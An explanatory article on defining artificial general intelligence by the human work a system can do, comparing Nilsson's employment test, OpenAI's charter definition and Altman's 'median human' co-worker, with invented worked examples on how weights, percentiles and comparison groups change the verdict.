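# Defining AGI by human-equivalent work: the average employable human, the average knowledge worker and the alternatives

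## What it means to define AGI by human work

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad ability at or above some human standard. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not AGI, because it can do nothing else. An AGI could prepare a tax return, plan a trip and fix a faulty computer program, as a person can. People have disagreed about the human standard for as long as the term has existed. One popular kind of definition, a work criterion, counts a system as AGI when it can do the work people are paid for as well as some specified kind of person does. The standard may be an average employable human, an average knowledge worker, or the people who hold most of the jobs in an economy, and these differ more than their names suggest.

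### Where the term came from

The first known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" already tied it to work. It appeared in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 conference paper by Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, on how new technologies might upset the military balance. Gubrud defined advanced AGI as systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can serve in "any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. The examples were running a mine or a factory, flying an aeroplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. The systems did not have to be conscious or have any other quality irrelevant to their application.

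The term spread by another route. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, reports that the AI researcher Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001 for a book that Ben Goertzel was preparing. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, dates Legg's suggestion to "2002 or so". The book's working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative. The alternative "strong AI" implied that existing systems were weak, and the philosopher John Searle had already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. Legg's suggestion lacked "pizazz", Goertzel recalled in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), but nobody offered a better one.

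The book did not mention jobs and described AGI by its mental qualities: some self-understanding, autonomous self-control, and the ability to solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones. So the term has had two meanings from early on, one about what a system could be used for and one about what kind of mind it has. When Burnell and colleagues quote Gubrud's definition, they omit the words "industrial or military", perhaps by accident, which removes most of its connection with work.

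### What an operational definition is for

An operational definition specifies what someone would have to do and observe to decide whether a word applies. Alan Turing made the best-known attempt at one for machine intelligence in 1950. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), Turing found the question of whether machines can think unanswerable and replaced it with a game in which a judge exchanges text with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart.

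Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* that modern language models pass some versions of the Turing test, and conclude that it is too weak a test for AGI. They keep its underlying principle that what a machine can do is easier to measure than whether it thinks, and matters more for its effects. Work criteria follow the same principle but replace conversation with employment as the test, as the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005. Burnell and colleagues argue that without an agreed way to measure AGI, people overrate or underrate the tools they already have, and policymakers struggle to write sensible rules for the next ones.

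### Tasks, jobs and human baselines

A task is one piece of work, such as reconciling a month's invoices. A job is the bundle of tasks that one employer pays one person to do. An occupation is a class of similar jobs, such as all the accounts clerk jobs in a country. Knowledge work is handling information, usually at a computer, and a knowledge worker is someone whose job is mostly knowledge work.

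A job involves more than the tasks in its advertisement. In *Functional vs. Technical AGI*, the technology writer Daniel Miessler says a programmer's job includes going through onboarding, joining video calls, taking direction from managers, testing colleagues' code, and adjusting when a project's scope changes. A system's success at coding tasks would not show that it could do the rest of the job.

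The claim that an AI does a task "as well as a person" requires a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on the same task under stated conditions. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed standard for reporting AI tests, asks evaluators to disclose which humans they used, under which conditions, and how they made the comparison with the AI fair. Few evaluators do so. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, drawn from a widely used toolkit for models that handle images. Only 49 of the reports gave any human baseline, and only one of those mentioned a time limit for the people.

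Human baselines can also represent very different groups of people. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education, working with the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose research experiments, recruited 24 people with research experience in the relevant fields, many from leading laboratories, and paid each to study the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two experts then attempted each task, with equal computing power and time and the same AI coding assistant, and the best attempt became the baseline. Both are respectable baselines, but a system could easily clear the first and fall well short of the second.

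### The general form

Every work criterion, however casually somebody words it, is a version of one statement. A system qualifies as AGI if, on at least a share q of a weighted task set T, it performs at or above the r-th percentile of a comparison group H, under stated conditions. In symbols, the system qualifies if

Σ w(t) · pass(t) ≥ q, summed over every task t in T.

Here pass(t) is 1 if the system performs task t at least as well as the person at the r-th percentile of H, and 0 otherwise. The weights w(t) add up to 1.

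**T, the task set,** is the list of tasks or jobs on which AI is compared with humans. It might contain all paid work, only work that a person can do at a computer, or the tasks in a single job.

**w, the weights,** set how much each item on the list counts. On the blog Astral Codex Ten, where one definition of AGI was the ability to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, a commenter asked whether that meant 90% of individual positions or 90% of types of job. The choice can determine whether a system counts as AGI. Suppose an economy has 100 workers: 60 carers earning $30,000 a year each, 30 clerks earning $50,000 and 10 programmers earning $150,000. A system can do all of the clerks' and programmers' work but none of the carers'. It covers two of the three occupations (67%), 40% of the workers, and $3.0 million of the $4.8 million wage bill (62.5%). If AGI must do "most" work, the system qualifies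 by occupation and by pay, but not by headcount.

**H, the comparison group,** is the set of people whose performance sets the standard, and **r** is the percentile within that group that the system has to reach. An r of 50 means the median person. How demanding that is depends on H. The median adult cannot write a working program or read an X-ray, so on those tasks an r of 50 requires almost nothing if H is all adults, but a lot if H is working programmers and radiologists. The standard also need not describe any real person, because the comparison runs task by task and few people would be exactly at the median on every task.

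**q, the coverage,** is the share of the weighted list on which the system must reach the standard. Some definitions require "most" of the list, which suggests anything above half, and others require 90% or all of it.

**The conditions** are all the other factors that could affect the comparison: how much training or company-specific information the system receives, which tools it may use, how closely a person supervises it, how long it may take and how much it may cost. For example, a system that does an accountant's job equally well but costs fifty times the accountant's salary passes only if cost is not among the conditions.

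Three well-known one-line definitions show how much of this form people usually fill in. OpenAI's 2018 charter uses the term for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described AGI in more everyday terms in the 2023 magazine profile *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age*, as "the equivalent of a median human that you could hire as a co-worker". Miessler (2026), in *I Think AGI Just Happened*, defines it as "an AI system that can replace an average knowledge worker".

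| Slot | OpenAI's charter | Altman's median human | Miessler's average knowledge worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task set (T) | Economically valuable work | Blank | One knowledge worker's job; which job is blank |
| Weights (w) | Economic value, with no stated measure | Blank | Blank |
| Comparison group (H) | "Humans" | People an employer could hire | Knowledge workers |
| Percentile (r) | Blank | 50th | "Average", with no measure of performance |
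| Coverage (q) | "Most" | Blank | Blank, though "replace" suggests the whole job |
| Conditions | "Highly autonomous"; the rest blank | Blank | Blank |

Altman has filled in some of the second column elsewhere. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Under Fire For Comparing Capabilities Of AGI* (IBTimes UK) quotes him limiting the tasks to what a remote coworker does at a computer and adding that the system should be able to learn to be a doctor or a competent programmer. He has not changed the first column. In *Our principles* (2026), he restates OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone but does not define the term. An earlier version of Miessler's "average", in *Why We'll Have AGI by 2025-2028* (2023), specified a worker on the average American knowledge worker's salary, which Miessler put at $87,342. That salary is precise, but it does not set a level of performance for a system to reach.

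Some fuller definitions specify a task set, a coverage and some of the conditions, but not the weights. In CEOInterviews' *Dwarkesh Patel on AGI definition*, the podcaster Patel defines AGI as a system that can do 98% of jobs at least as well, as fast and as cheaply as a human or, for near-term debates, one that can automate 95% of white-collar work. METR's *AGI*, an overview from a group that measures what AI systems can do, reserves the term for AI that can take over "the vast majority of non-physical work" and do it as well as an expert would, even on complicated projects that last months.

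### Why work became the yardstick

The main attraction of defining AGI by human work is that anyone can observe work. An employer can check whether the accounts balance, even though nobody can look inside a machine and see general intelligence. Miessler (2025), in *Why I Think Karpathy is Wrong on the AGI Timeline*, reduces the test to whether companies are replacing workers with the system. This is a slightly imperfect test, since law, habit and price also affect whom companies replace, but it gives a yes-or-no answer, which most definitions of intelligence do not.

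Work is also broad. An exam covers only what its author thought to include, but Miessler argues in *I Think AGI Just Happened* that even the most basic office job involves dozens or hundreds of unplanned small tasks in a day or a week. A system that handled them all would have shown generality without anyone having to design a test for it. The argument is strongest when one system does many jobs. Miessler, however, allows one system for customer service and a separate one for accounting, and counts each as AGI if it replaces its worker. On that reading, a well-built specialist system could qualify, and much of the breadth is lost.

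Defining AGI by human work also focuses on its consequences. Most people will feel the effects of AGI, if at all, through their wages, and Miessler chooses the replacement of knowledge workers as the thing "that matters most to humans (as opposed to AI people)". Gubrud argued more grimly in 1997 that people, more than materials or machinery, limit how much a country can produce and how long it can fight, so a machine that replaces people removes that limit.

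Critics object to using economic value as the measure of AGI. Morris and colleagues grant that it is a possible yardstick but doubt that it captures all of intelligence, because artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no clear price. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) goes further, arguing that definitions like OpenAI's reduce scientific and social questions to economic ones and are popular more because of incentives than merit. This objection is strongest against economic value as a research goal. Someone who only wants to know when office jobs are at risk can accept it and still use a definition based on jobs.

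### How a blank slot produces opposite verdicts

The same critics warn of an "illusion of consensus", in which people share the word AGI and assume they share a meaning. This can happen when a definition leaves out details, because each reader fills them in without noticing. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) points out that when company definitions mention "humans", they could mean the best human at each task, a human picked at random, or an average over everybody. Aguilera Briones calls these unstated details hidden parameters and holds that they largely determine whether a system counts as AGI.

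As a demonstration, Aguilera Briones tested one claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against several families of definition. The claim could meet definitions based on task performance. It did not meet those based on psychological testing, graded levels of ability or the efficiency of learning new skills, and it could not be judged under the economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing labour. The results differed because of the definitions, since the systems were the same throughout. One person did the scoring, and the evidence dated from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts may be out of date.

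A public disagreement in October 2025 had the same structure. Fortune (2025) reported that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, thought AGI was at least a decade away. Miessler replied within days that it would arrive before 2028, though he accepted nearly everything Karpathy had said about the limits of language models. They differed because Karpathy was using a definition from his time at OpenAI, while Miessler was comparing whole products built around a model, rather than the model alone, with the less capable half of knowledge workers.

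By July 2026 Miessler was 85% sure that AGI had arrived in the form of Claude Tag, an Anthropic product that works inside the office messaging service Slack and takes instructions there like a colleague. The evidence was Anthropic's documentation, a webinar, and an imagined employee called Chris, an administrator for thirteen years, whose reports, emails and meeting arrangements the system takes over in 37 minutes. If all this happened exactly as Miessler imagines, the system would pass a test that consisted of doing Chris's job. But replacing one administrator would be almost no evidence that it could do 90% of all knowledge-work jobs, and a reader who used that criterion could accept every detail of the story and still say that AGI had not arrived.

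## The ability to do most jobs in the economy

Some work criteria apply to a whole economy rather than a single job. Nils Nilsson, one of AI's founding researchers, proposed an early and detailed one, the employment test, in 2005. The best known is the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. Nilsson wanted a single machine that could learn any job, which the charter does not clearly require.

### Nilsson's employment test

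Nilsson set out the test in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, an article in AI Magazine. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reprints the main passage. AI programs pass if they can do "the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", and progress towards human-level AI is the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. The test can therefore measure progress long before any machine passes. For example, machines that could do 300 of 1,500 jobs would score 20%.

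Nilsson printed a sample of 22 job titles from America's Job Bank, a list of more than 1,500 jobs according to Nilsson (2008), in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*. The sample includes computer programmer, paralegal and financial examiner, as well as dishwasher, roofer's helper, home health aide, and marriage and family counsellor. Nilsson (2010), in a book on the history of AI, confirms that the test covers every kind of paid job, from unskilled labour to management.

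At least eight of the 22 jobs are plainly manual, so a program without a body could do at most 14 of them, or 64%. The library assistant, tour guide, security guard and shop assistant arguably have to be on site as well, which would leave only 10 jobs, or 45%. Whether software alone could ever do "most" of the jobs on this list depends on whether those four require physical presence.

Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult, and replied by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, since "humans do all of those things."

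The article is less consistent about how much work machines would have to do. The test refers to "the jobs" that humans do, but *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes a passage in which Nilsson wrote of automating "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay". Nilsson presents this automation as a necessary consequence of human-level AI, which is a weaker claim than a definition, because someone might automate most paid tasks with a thousand unrelated programs without building human-level AI.

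Nilsson's article argues for general-purpose, "educable" systems rather than a thousand unrelated programs. These systems would start with a modest set of built-in abilities, including the ability to learn, and people would then teach them to do any of thousands of jobs. Nilsson had been making this case since the 1990s, and his reasoning appears in a 1996 challenge to build a robot that runs errands in an ordinary office building with no special equipment for robots. The robot would have to do, or learn to do, anything the occupants could reasonably expect of a machine with its sensors and arms, and work for a year without going back to the factory for reprogramming. Nilsson thought that the builders could not foresee every request, so the robot would have to plan and learn for itself. The same reasoning applies even more to a whole economy, where the range of tasks is much wider.

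Adams and colleagues, twelve researchers whose article grew out of a 2009 workshop at the University of Tennessee, adopted Nilsson's statement as a "pragmatic" goal for the field. They thought human intelligence was too varied for a fine-grained measure of AGI, and a high-level goal was the best they could agree on. They also shared the preference for teachable systems, and their first requirement was that new tasks need no reprogramming. IBM's Watson had just beaten two champions at the quiz show Jeopardy, but it would have needed significant reprogramming to do insurance or call-centre work. They compared this to performing brain surgery on a person before each new kind of task.

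Their milestones, however, follow a child's mental development from birth to adulthood rather than the ability to do jobs. This was probably sensible in 2012, when by their own account even the most impressive systems lacked the common sense of a typical five-year-old. Nearly every job on Nilsson's list would have been out of reach, so a score based on jobs would have stayed near zero and been of little use to researchers.

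### The charter, phrase by phrase

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, reserves the name AGI for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) summed up the company's aim more loosely, as making machines smarter than people. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* also uses the looser version, describing AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans" without mentioning work. A system might meet this looser definition but not the charter's if, for example, it reasoned better than any physicist but could not do most jobs.

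The charter's definition of AGI matters because one of OpenAI's commitments depends on it. If a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI has promised to stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, which nobody can estimate without knowing what counts as AGI.

"Highly autonomous" excludes tools that a person has to operate. A spreadsheet adds faster than any bookkeeper, but someone still has to decide what goes into it. The charter does not specify how much autonomy is enough. It presumably does not require complete independence, since employees take instructions and managers check their work. Nilsson's office robot suggests one possible measure, which is how long a system can keep working before its makers have to step in.

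"Outperform" means to do better, so a system that exactly equalled human workers at every job would fail. Nilsson set a lower standard by requiring only acceptable work, since employers routinely accept work that is below average. Other companies' descriptions differ on this point. Fletcher and Khan quote Microsoft as saying that AGI commonly means AI that can match people at all tasks, and Google as describing it as AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. The gap between matching and exceeding may be small in practice if speed counts as performance, because a system that drafts as well as a good paralegal and works all night completes more work in a week.

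"Economically valuable work" is broader than paid jobs. A parent who looks after a child at home does work that other families pay a nanny to do. *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) criticises Nilsson's test for leaving out the unseen and mostly unpaid tasks that people do online. The charter's wording could include unpaid work, though without wages it is hard to say how much it should count. The wording also includes physical work, since it has no restriction to office jobs.

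*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) raises a different objection: work with economic value is only a subset of all tasks, so the definition is "clearly not General". This is true, but it is a weak reason to choose another human standard, because the paper also holds that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way and rejects definitions based on human abilities for that reason.

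### Most of what?

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting research, notes that OpenAI's charter leaves open both which tasks qualify and what "most" means. Still, "most" has an advantage over "all", which some surveys of researchers use. AI Impacts (2014), a project that studies the future of AI, points out that machines might never fully replace waiters because a few customers prefer human ones. That would be an odd reason to say AGI had not been achieved.

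But "most" depends on whether one counts occupations, workers or pay, as in the earlier example of carers, clerks and programmers. A second invented economy has four occupations, all from Nilsson's list.

| Occupation | Workers | Wage bill ($10,000s a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Financial examiners | 10 | 50 |
| Receptionists | 20 | 40 |
| Paralegals | 10 | 30 |
| Hand packers | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 100 | 200 |

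A desk system can do the first three jobs but cannot pack. It covers three of the four occupations (75%), 40 of the 100 workers (40%) and 120 of the 200 units of pay (60%). As before, it falls short of a majority only when measured by number of workers.

Now suppose a rival company sells a robot that can only pack. It covers 25% of occupations, 60% of workers and 40% of pay. The two machines have no job in common, yet each does "most" of the work on some measure. The word "general" was supposed to exclude single-purpose machines like the packing robot, which is a good reason not to rely on headcount alone.

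Counting occupations has a different weakness, because the result depends on how the list divides up the work. If a statistician split the hand packers into six occupations of ten workers each, by what they pack, there would be nine occupations and the desk system would cover only three, or 33%. One older survey definition, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes to Müller and Bostrom, has this problem because it refers to "most human professions".

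Weighting jobs by pay fits the charter's words best, since pay is the most readily available measure of what work is worth to an employer. It is still a rough measure, because it gives one financial examiner nearly four times the weight of one hand packer, and few people think wages track the value of work that exactly.

It also matters whether "work" means whole jobs or separate tasks. A system that could do 80% of the tasks in each of the four occupations, but never the remaining 20%, could not do any of the jobs completely. Nilsson's article uses both words, so the system could score high or zero, depending on whether tasks or jobs are counted.

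These choices could be worth a lot of money. Fletcher and Khan describe an agreement, linked to Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, under which Microsoft would not benefit from any AGI that OpenAI produced. They also report that independent experts would have to verify a declaration of AGI. Experts using the charter's wording would first have to choose a measure, and for a machine like the desk system, that choice would decide the verdict. Aguilera Briones argues that a definition is less suitable as a public standard if its author profits from a particular verdict, though that doesn't make it false. This concern is stronger when the definition leaves so much to choose. OpenAI may now care less about the term. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes the company's latest principles as more concerned with the present than the charter was.

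### No person could pass

One objection is that no human can do most jobs. A versatile person might manage a few dozen of the 1,500 jobs in America's Job Bank without further training. If humans are the model of general intelligence, a test that every one of them would fail seems to measure something other than general intelligence. Nilsson's reply to the colleagues who found the test too difficult does not answer this objection, because humans can do all of those jobs only collectively.

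In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define AGI by the abilities that well-educated individuals often have, rather than by "a superhuman aggregate" of what all such people know and can do together. They call this human-level AI and distinguish it from "economy-level AI".

MIRI's *What is AGI?*, a 2013 post from an AI research institute, favours Nilsson's test and takes the objection seriously. It proposes making the test exact by fixing a list of economically important jobs and giving the machine a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for an American commercial driver's licence. It admits that this is a bit unfair, since probably no one could pass the exams for any long list of jobs. But it suggests that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all of them, given a lifetime to train for each. A machine with a near-perfect memory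 and no need for sleep could finish the training much sooner.

This reply explains why a system with human-like generality might eventually pass, but the test is still not a fair measure of that generality, because the same system would fail on its first day. A bright school-leaver likewise has plenty of general intelligence but could do few jobs without training. A fairer test would give the system as much training for each job as a person normally gets, and then examine it on that job alone. Many people could pass that exam for receptionist, dishwasher or hand packer, and some could pass it for financial examiner.

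The other reply is to accept the objection and keep the test. Someone who wants to know when machines could carry out most of a country's production needs a test of that much ability, whether or not one person could do the same. I can't find a good argument against this defence of the test's usefulness, but it concedes that the name doesn't fit.

 A system that passed would have the skills of a whole workforce, and "human-level" would be a poor description of it.

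### The list of jobs changes

Machines also change the work that people do. Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, reports that agriculture employed 41% of the American workforce in 1900 and 2% in 2000, mostly because of new technologies, including automated machinery. The same set of machines, able to do every farm job but no others, would therefore score 41% by headcount on the jobs of 1900 and 2% on the jobs of 2000.

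Defining AGI as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work can include machines that clearly aren't AGI. In a country where farming employed 70% of workers, engines that ploughed, reaped and threshed better than people would have met the definition.

The target can also become harder to reach. When machines take over some jobs, people move to others, and human work increasingly consists of what machines cannot yet do. Weighting jobs by pay has the same effect even if nobody changes jobs. If competition from the desk system halved pay in its three occupations, their wage bill would fall from 120 to 60 and the economy's total from 200 to 140. The system's share would drop from 60% to 43%, so it would no longer do "most" of the work, even though it could still do the same jobs.

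One remedy is to fix the list of jobs and their weights at a date. A definition could require a system to do 90% of the jobs that existed in the United States in 2025, weighted by that year's wages. Nilsson came close to this in 2010 by referring to what "we now pay humans to do". The 2005 article had already made a related change. MIRI notes that the article first required machines to perform the jobs and later required only that they be able to automate them, partly because many jobs would disappear, as making buggy whips had. Under the later test, a job can stay on the list after people stop doing it, and employers don't have to actually use the machines.

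A fixed list of jobs stops the target from moving further away, but it excludes engines and other machinery only if its date is late enough. Modern farm machinery could do much of the work on a list from 1800. A fixed list also goes out of date, so a system that passed the 2025 list in 2060 might be bad at the work people were doing by then.

Requiring autonomy excludes the engines more directly, since a threshing machine needed a crew to feed and tend it. But a driverless harvester needs no crew, and a farming economy with driverless harvesters, ploughs and milking machines could meet the charter's definition without anything resembling general intelligence. The definition has to require one general system to exclude that case.

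### One system or many

The charter uses the plural "systems", which leaves unclear whether each system must be able to do most work or whether all of them together must. For example, "Buses carry most of the city's commuters" does not mean that any one bus carries most of them. If the systems are counted together, a company could reach AGI by building a separate program for every occupation.

MIRI's post describes an extreme case, a "Kludge AI" that combines many of the best narrow programs. It would be superhuman at a few tasks and terrible at most. The post observes that individual people are similar, since most of us are good at a few things and bad at nearly everything else. The post does not count the Kludge AI as general because it could not use what it had learned in one field to deal with another.

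Counting machines would not distinguish one general system from a collection of specialized programs. Nilsson's 2008 lecture quotes Turing's observation that one universal computer can do the work of many special machines, given the right programs. A company could therefore put 1,500 unrelated programs on one computer, behind one chat window, and sell them as a single system.

A better test is whether the system can learn a job that its makers did not prepare it for. It is general in Nilsson's sense if it can learn the job from instructions, documents and practice, as a new employee does, without engineers having to write another program. An evaluator could check this by drawing fifty jobs at random from a long list after the makers had finished their work. The collection of special programs would do only those of the fifty jobs that its makers had foreseen.

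For some purposes, a collection of specialised programs should still count. A paralegal can lose a job to a specialised legal program or to a general system, so someone forecasting wages can reasonably add up everything that machines can do. But when new kinds of work appear, a collection built for the jobs of 2025 would need a new program for each one, while a teachable system could learn them, perhaps faster than human applicants.

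## The average employable human as the standard

A test based on most jobs in the economy requires the skills of a whole workforce, which no single person has. Sam Altman's definition of AGI instead compares the system with one ordinary employee, "a median human that you could hire as a co-worker". But it does not specify what this employee has already learned, and on one common interpretation the system would still need the skills of a whole workforce.

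### Where the phrase came from

Altman was using the phrase at least a year before it became well known. In August 2022 the investor Reid Hoffman interviewed him about the current state of AI and what would come next (*AI for the Next Era*), at a summit run by Hoffman's venture capital firm, Greylock. Greylock's summary of the video, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2022), includes what seems to be the earliest statement of the definition. An AGI would be equivalent to a median human and could become good at various tasks, as a competent co-worker can. Its essential ability would be the "meta-skill" of learning to figure things out. Superintelligence would mean a system smarter than all humans combined.

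The phrase reached a wide audience in September 2023, when Elizabeth Weil quoted it in a New York magazine profile of Altman. Fortune (2023) names the magazine correctly, and the profile itself describes Weil as a features writer there. IBTimes UK and the Oxford Internet Institute's *Tech bros like OpenAI's Sam Altman keep obsessing* (2023) wrongly attribute the profile to the New Yorker.

IBTimes UK also repeats a claim that Altman used the phrase on Lex Fridman's podcast in 2022. The year or the podcast must be wrong, because Weil dates Altman's appearance on the show to March 2023, and the podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman* labels a later interview as his second. The 2022 remark probably comes from the Hoffman interview. If so, Altman's comment that an AGI could learn to be a doctor or a very competent coder was part of the definition from the start, and the median human always meant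 someone who could learn a new job.

Altman has been less attached to the definition since. In October 2023, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ChatGPT would have passed for an AGI*, he expected AI to take over average services first while human experts stayed ahead in their own fields. That is consistent with a median standard, which a system can meet while experts still outperform it. On a later podcast quoted by Windows Central, he said of AGI that "we never defined that" and proposed agreeing that it "kinda went whooshing by", though he had defined it publicly at least twice. His suggested definition of superintelligence is also about jobs, but it requires a system to be a better American president, chief executive or head of a large laboratory than any person.

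### The public criticism

Weil offered the phrase as an example of Altman being tone-deaf. IBTimes UK reported that Brent Mittelstadt, director of research at the Oxford Internet Institute, called the comparison of AI with median or average humans "a bit offensive". It also quoted a post by Jon Lam, a critic of generative AI, who found the phrase classist and suggestive of eugenics. Lam thought such dehumanising language made the public care less about the people AI companies would displace.

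These complaints are about respect, and an insulting definition could still be precise. But the phrase also depends on the doubtful factual assumption that people can be put in a single ranking from worst to best, with the median human in the middle. The ranking changes with the task. Someone who is average at bookkeeping may be excellent at calming an angry customer and hopeless at plumbing.

### Three people the phrase could describe

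Suppose typical adults with no training score 20 out of 100 on a bookkeeping test, ordinary recruits who have just finished the normal training score 60, and working bookkeepers score 80. An AI system that scored 65 would easily beat the untrained adults, narrowly beat the recruits and clearly lose to the working bookkeepers. Altman's phrase could refer to any of these three groups.

The untrained adult is the easiest standard to beat at anything that takes study. The post *2022 was the year AGI arrived (Just don't call it that)* uses roughly this standard when it declares that AI has passed the intelligence of an average human being. Its evidence includes a score in the 52nd percentile on the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and a slightly below-average score on an IQ test. These scores, which come from tests rather than jobs, are weak evidence even for the post's own claim, because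 people who sit the SAT are mostly school pupils preparing for university, and a below-average IQ score does not pass the average.

However, the untrained adult isn't always easy to beat. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' collection of definitions includes a test associated with Steve Wozniak, Apple's co-founder, in which a machine has to enter an average American home, find the ingredients and make a cup of coffee. Almost any adult could do this without training, but it was far beyond robots when the test appeared in 2010. A system could outscore untrained adults at bookkeeping, law and chemistry and still be worse than them at household tasks like this one.

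The trained recruit fits Altman's words better, because Altman stressed learning and employers hire people they expect to teach. In *Barnettian AGI*, a post about how to test for AGI, a partly fictionalised version of the computer scientist Viliam Lisý takes a similar view, that an ordinary person can do a typical range of jobs given "a finite training period". That period could be very long, since a surgeon trains for more than a decade. But one commenter on the post expected to be able to do more than half of human jobs after about three weeks of training for each, if language were no barrier. That is believable if jobs are weighted by how many people do them, because common jobs such as cashier and assembly-line worker are fairly quick to learn.

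Long training creates a problem because the average adult might never finish it. In *OpenAI's Purpose is to Build AGI, and What That Means*, Miessler (2023) understands Altman to mean a co-worker with the median IQ of 100, and objects that a solid programmer, attorney or scientist needs a higher one, suggesting about 120. On the usual scale, with a standard deviation of 15, about 9% of people score above 120. If Miessler is right, Altman's median human could not become a doctor or a very competent coder, so the two halves of Altman's definition describe different people. The 120 is a rough guess, and IQ predicts job performance imperfectly, but it would be surprising if half of all adults could qualify as doctors.

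An evaluator who uses the trained recruit as the standard therefore has three options for medicine. Comparing the system with an average adult who tried and failed to complete medical school would set a very low standard. Leaving medicine out would make the list of jobs less general. Comparing the system with qualified doctors would mean abandoning the average adult as the standard for that job.

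The result also depends on whether the system gets the same training as the recruit. Suppose the system in the example scores 40 at first and reaches 65 only after reading the bookkeeping firm's manual and correcting some practice accounts. It seems fair to count the 65, since the recruit also had lessons. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng (2026), an AI researcher and educator, proposes a test in which the system can be trained as a recruit would be. A judge designs several days of work on a computer, which might begin with training as a call-centre operator and continue with real calls and regular feedback. The judge does not reveal the job in advance, so developers cannot tune a system to it. Ng sets the pass mark at the performance of a skilled human, which is higher than Altman's wording suggests. To test Altman's definition, one could keep Ng's procedure and have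 ordinary recruits do the same training and work.

The third candidate is the average person who already does the job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* quotes Müller and Bostrom's survey definition, which requires machines to do most professions "at least as well as a typical human". A typical human can't do most professions, so the phrase is most sensibly read as a typical member of each profession. The system that scored 65 would fall 15 points short of this standard for bookkeeping.

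### A composite worker

The average jobholder is a modest standard for any one job, but no real person meets it across many jobs. Working bookkeepers score 80 because people who like working with figures apply for the job, employers choose among them, and those hired then practise for years. Plumbers and translators are selected and trained for their own work in the same way. A standard that combines these jobs gives one imaginary worker the benefit of all that selection and training.

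Here are invented scores for three workers, each good at one job, and for a system that is fairly good at all three.

| | Bookkeeping | Plumbing | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper | 80 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Plumber | 20 | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| Translator | 20 | 20 | 80 | 40 |
| Average jobholder in each job | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| System | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |

The system's average score is 25 points higher than any worker's, but it does each job less well than the person who holds it. It is more general than anyone in the table, yet no employer who could hire one of the specialists would choose it on quality alone.

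*Clarifying and predicting AGI*, a post that forecasts what AI will be able to do, similarly distinguishes beating any individual across many domains from beating the best individual in each. For example, if AI wrote business plans for every company that had hired the consultancy McKinsey, its plans might be better on average than any one person's plans for all those companies, even if a shipping specialist still wrote a better plan for a shipping firm. The system in the table likewise beats each individual but not the group.

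Some critics conclude that humans are a poor model for AGI. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, argues that humans are not general intelligences, so human-level AI and AGI are different things. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) holds that human competence is an adaptation to a narrow range of tasks, and that calling a machine "human-level" is a "sociological comparison" which cannot support a theoretical definition. This objection is reasonable against a mathematical theory of intelligence but much weaker against a work criterion, which is meant to compare machines with people. An employer deciding whether a machine can replace a bookkeeper needs that comparison.

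### Mean or median, where and when

"Average" can mean the median (the middle score) or the mean (the total of the scores divided by the number of people). Altman chose the median. A commenter quoted in *Taboo human-level intelligence* had always taken "human-level" to refer to the median or perhaps the mean, and seemed to think the choice hardly mattered.

The choice between mean and median can matter a lot for skilled work. Suppose ten adults take the bookkeeping test. Nine have never kept accounts and score 12 each, while the tenth is a very good bookkeeper and scores 92. The mean is 20 and the median is 12, so a system that scores 15 beats the median adult but not the mean. The mean also exceeds the median for other skills that a few people have and most lack.

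The standard also depends on the country. If the test is in English, the median adult in the United States might score 20, while the median adult in the world could not read the questions. *The Relativity of AGI* lists culture, education and access to tools among the differences that keep "human" from having a fixed meaning as a comparison group. Translating the test would not remove every difference, because bookkeeping rules vary between countries and adults in richer countries have usually had more schooling.

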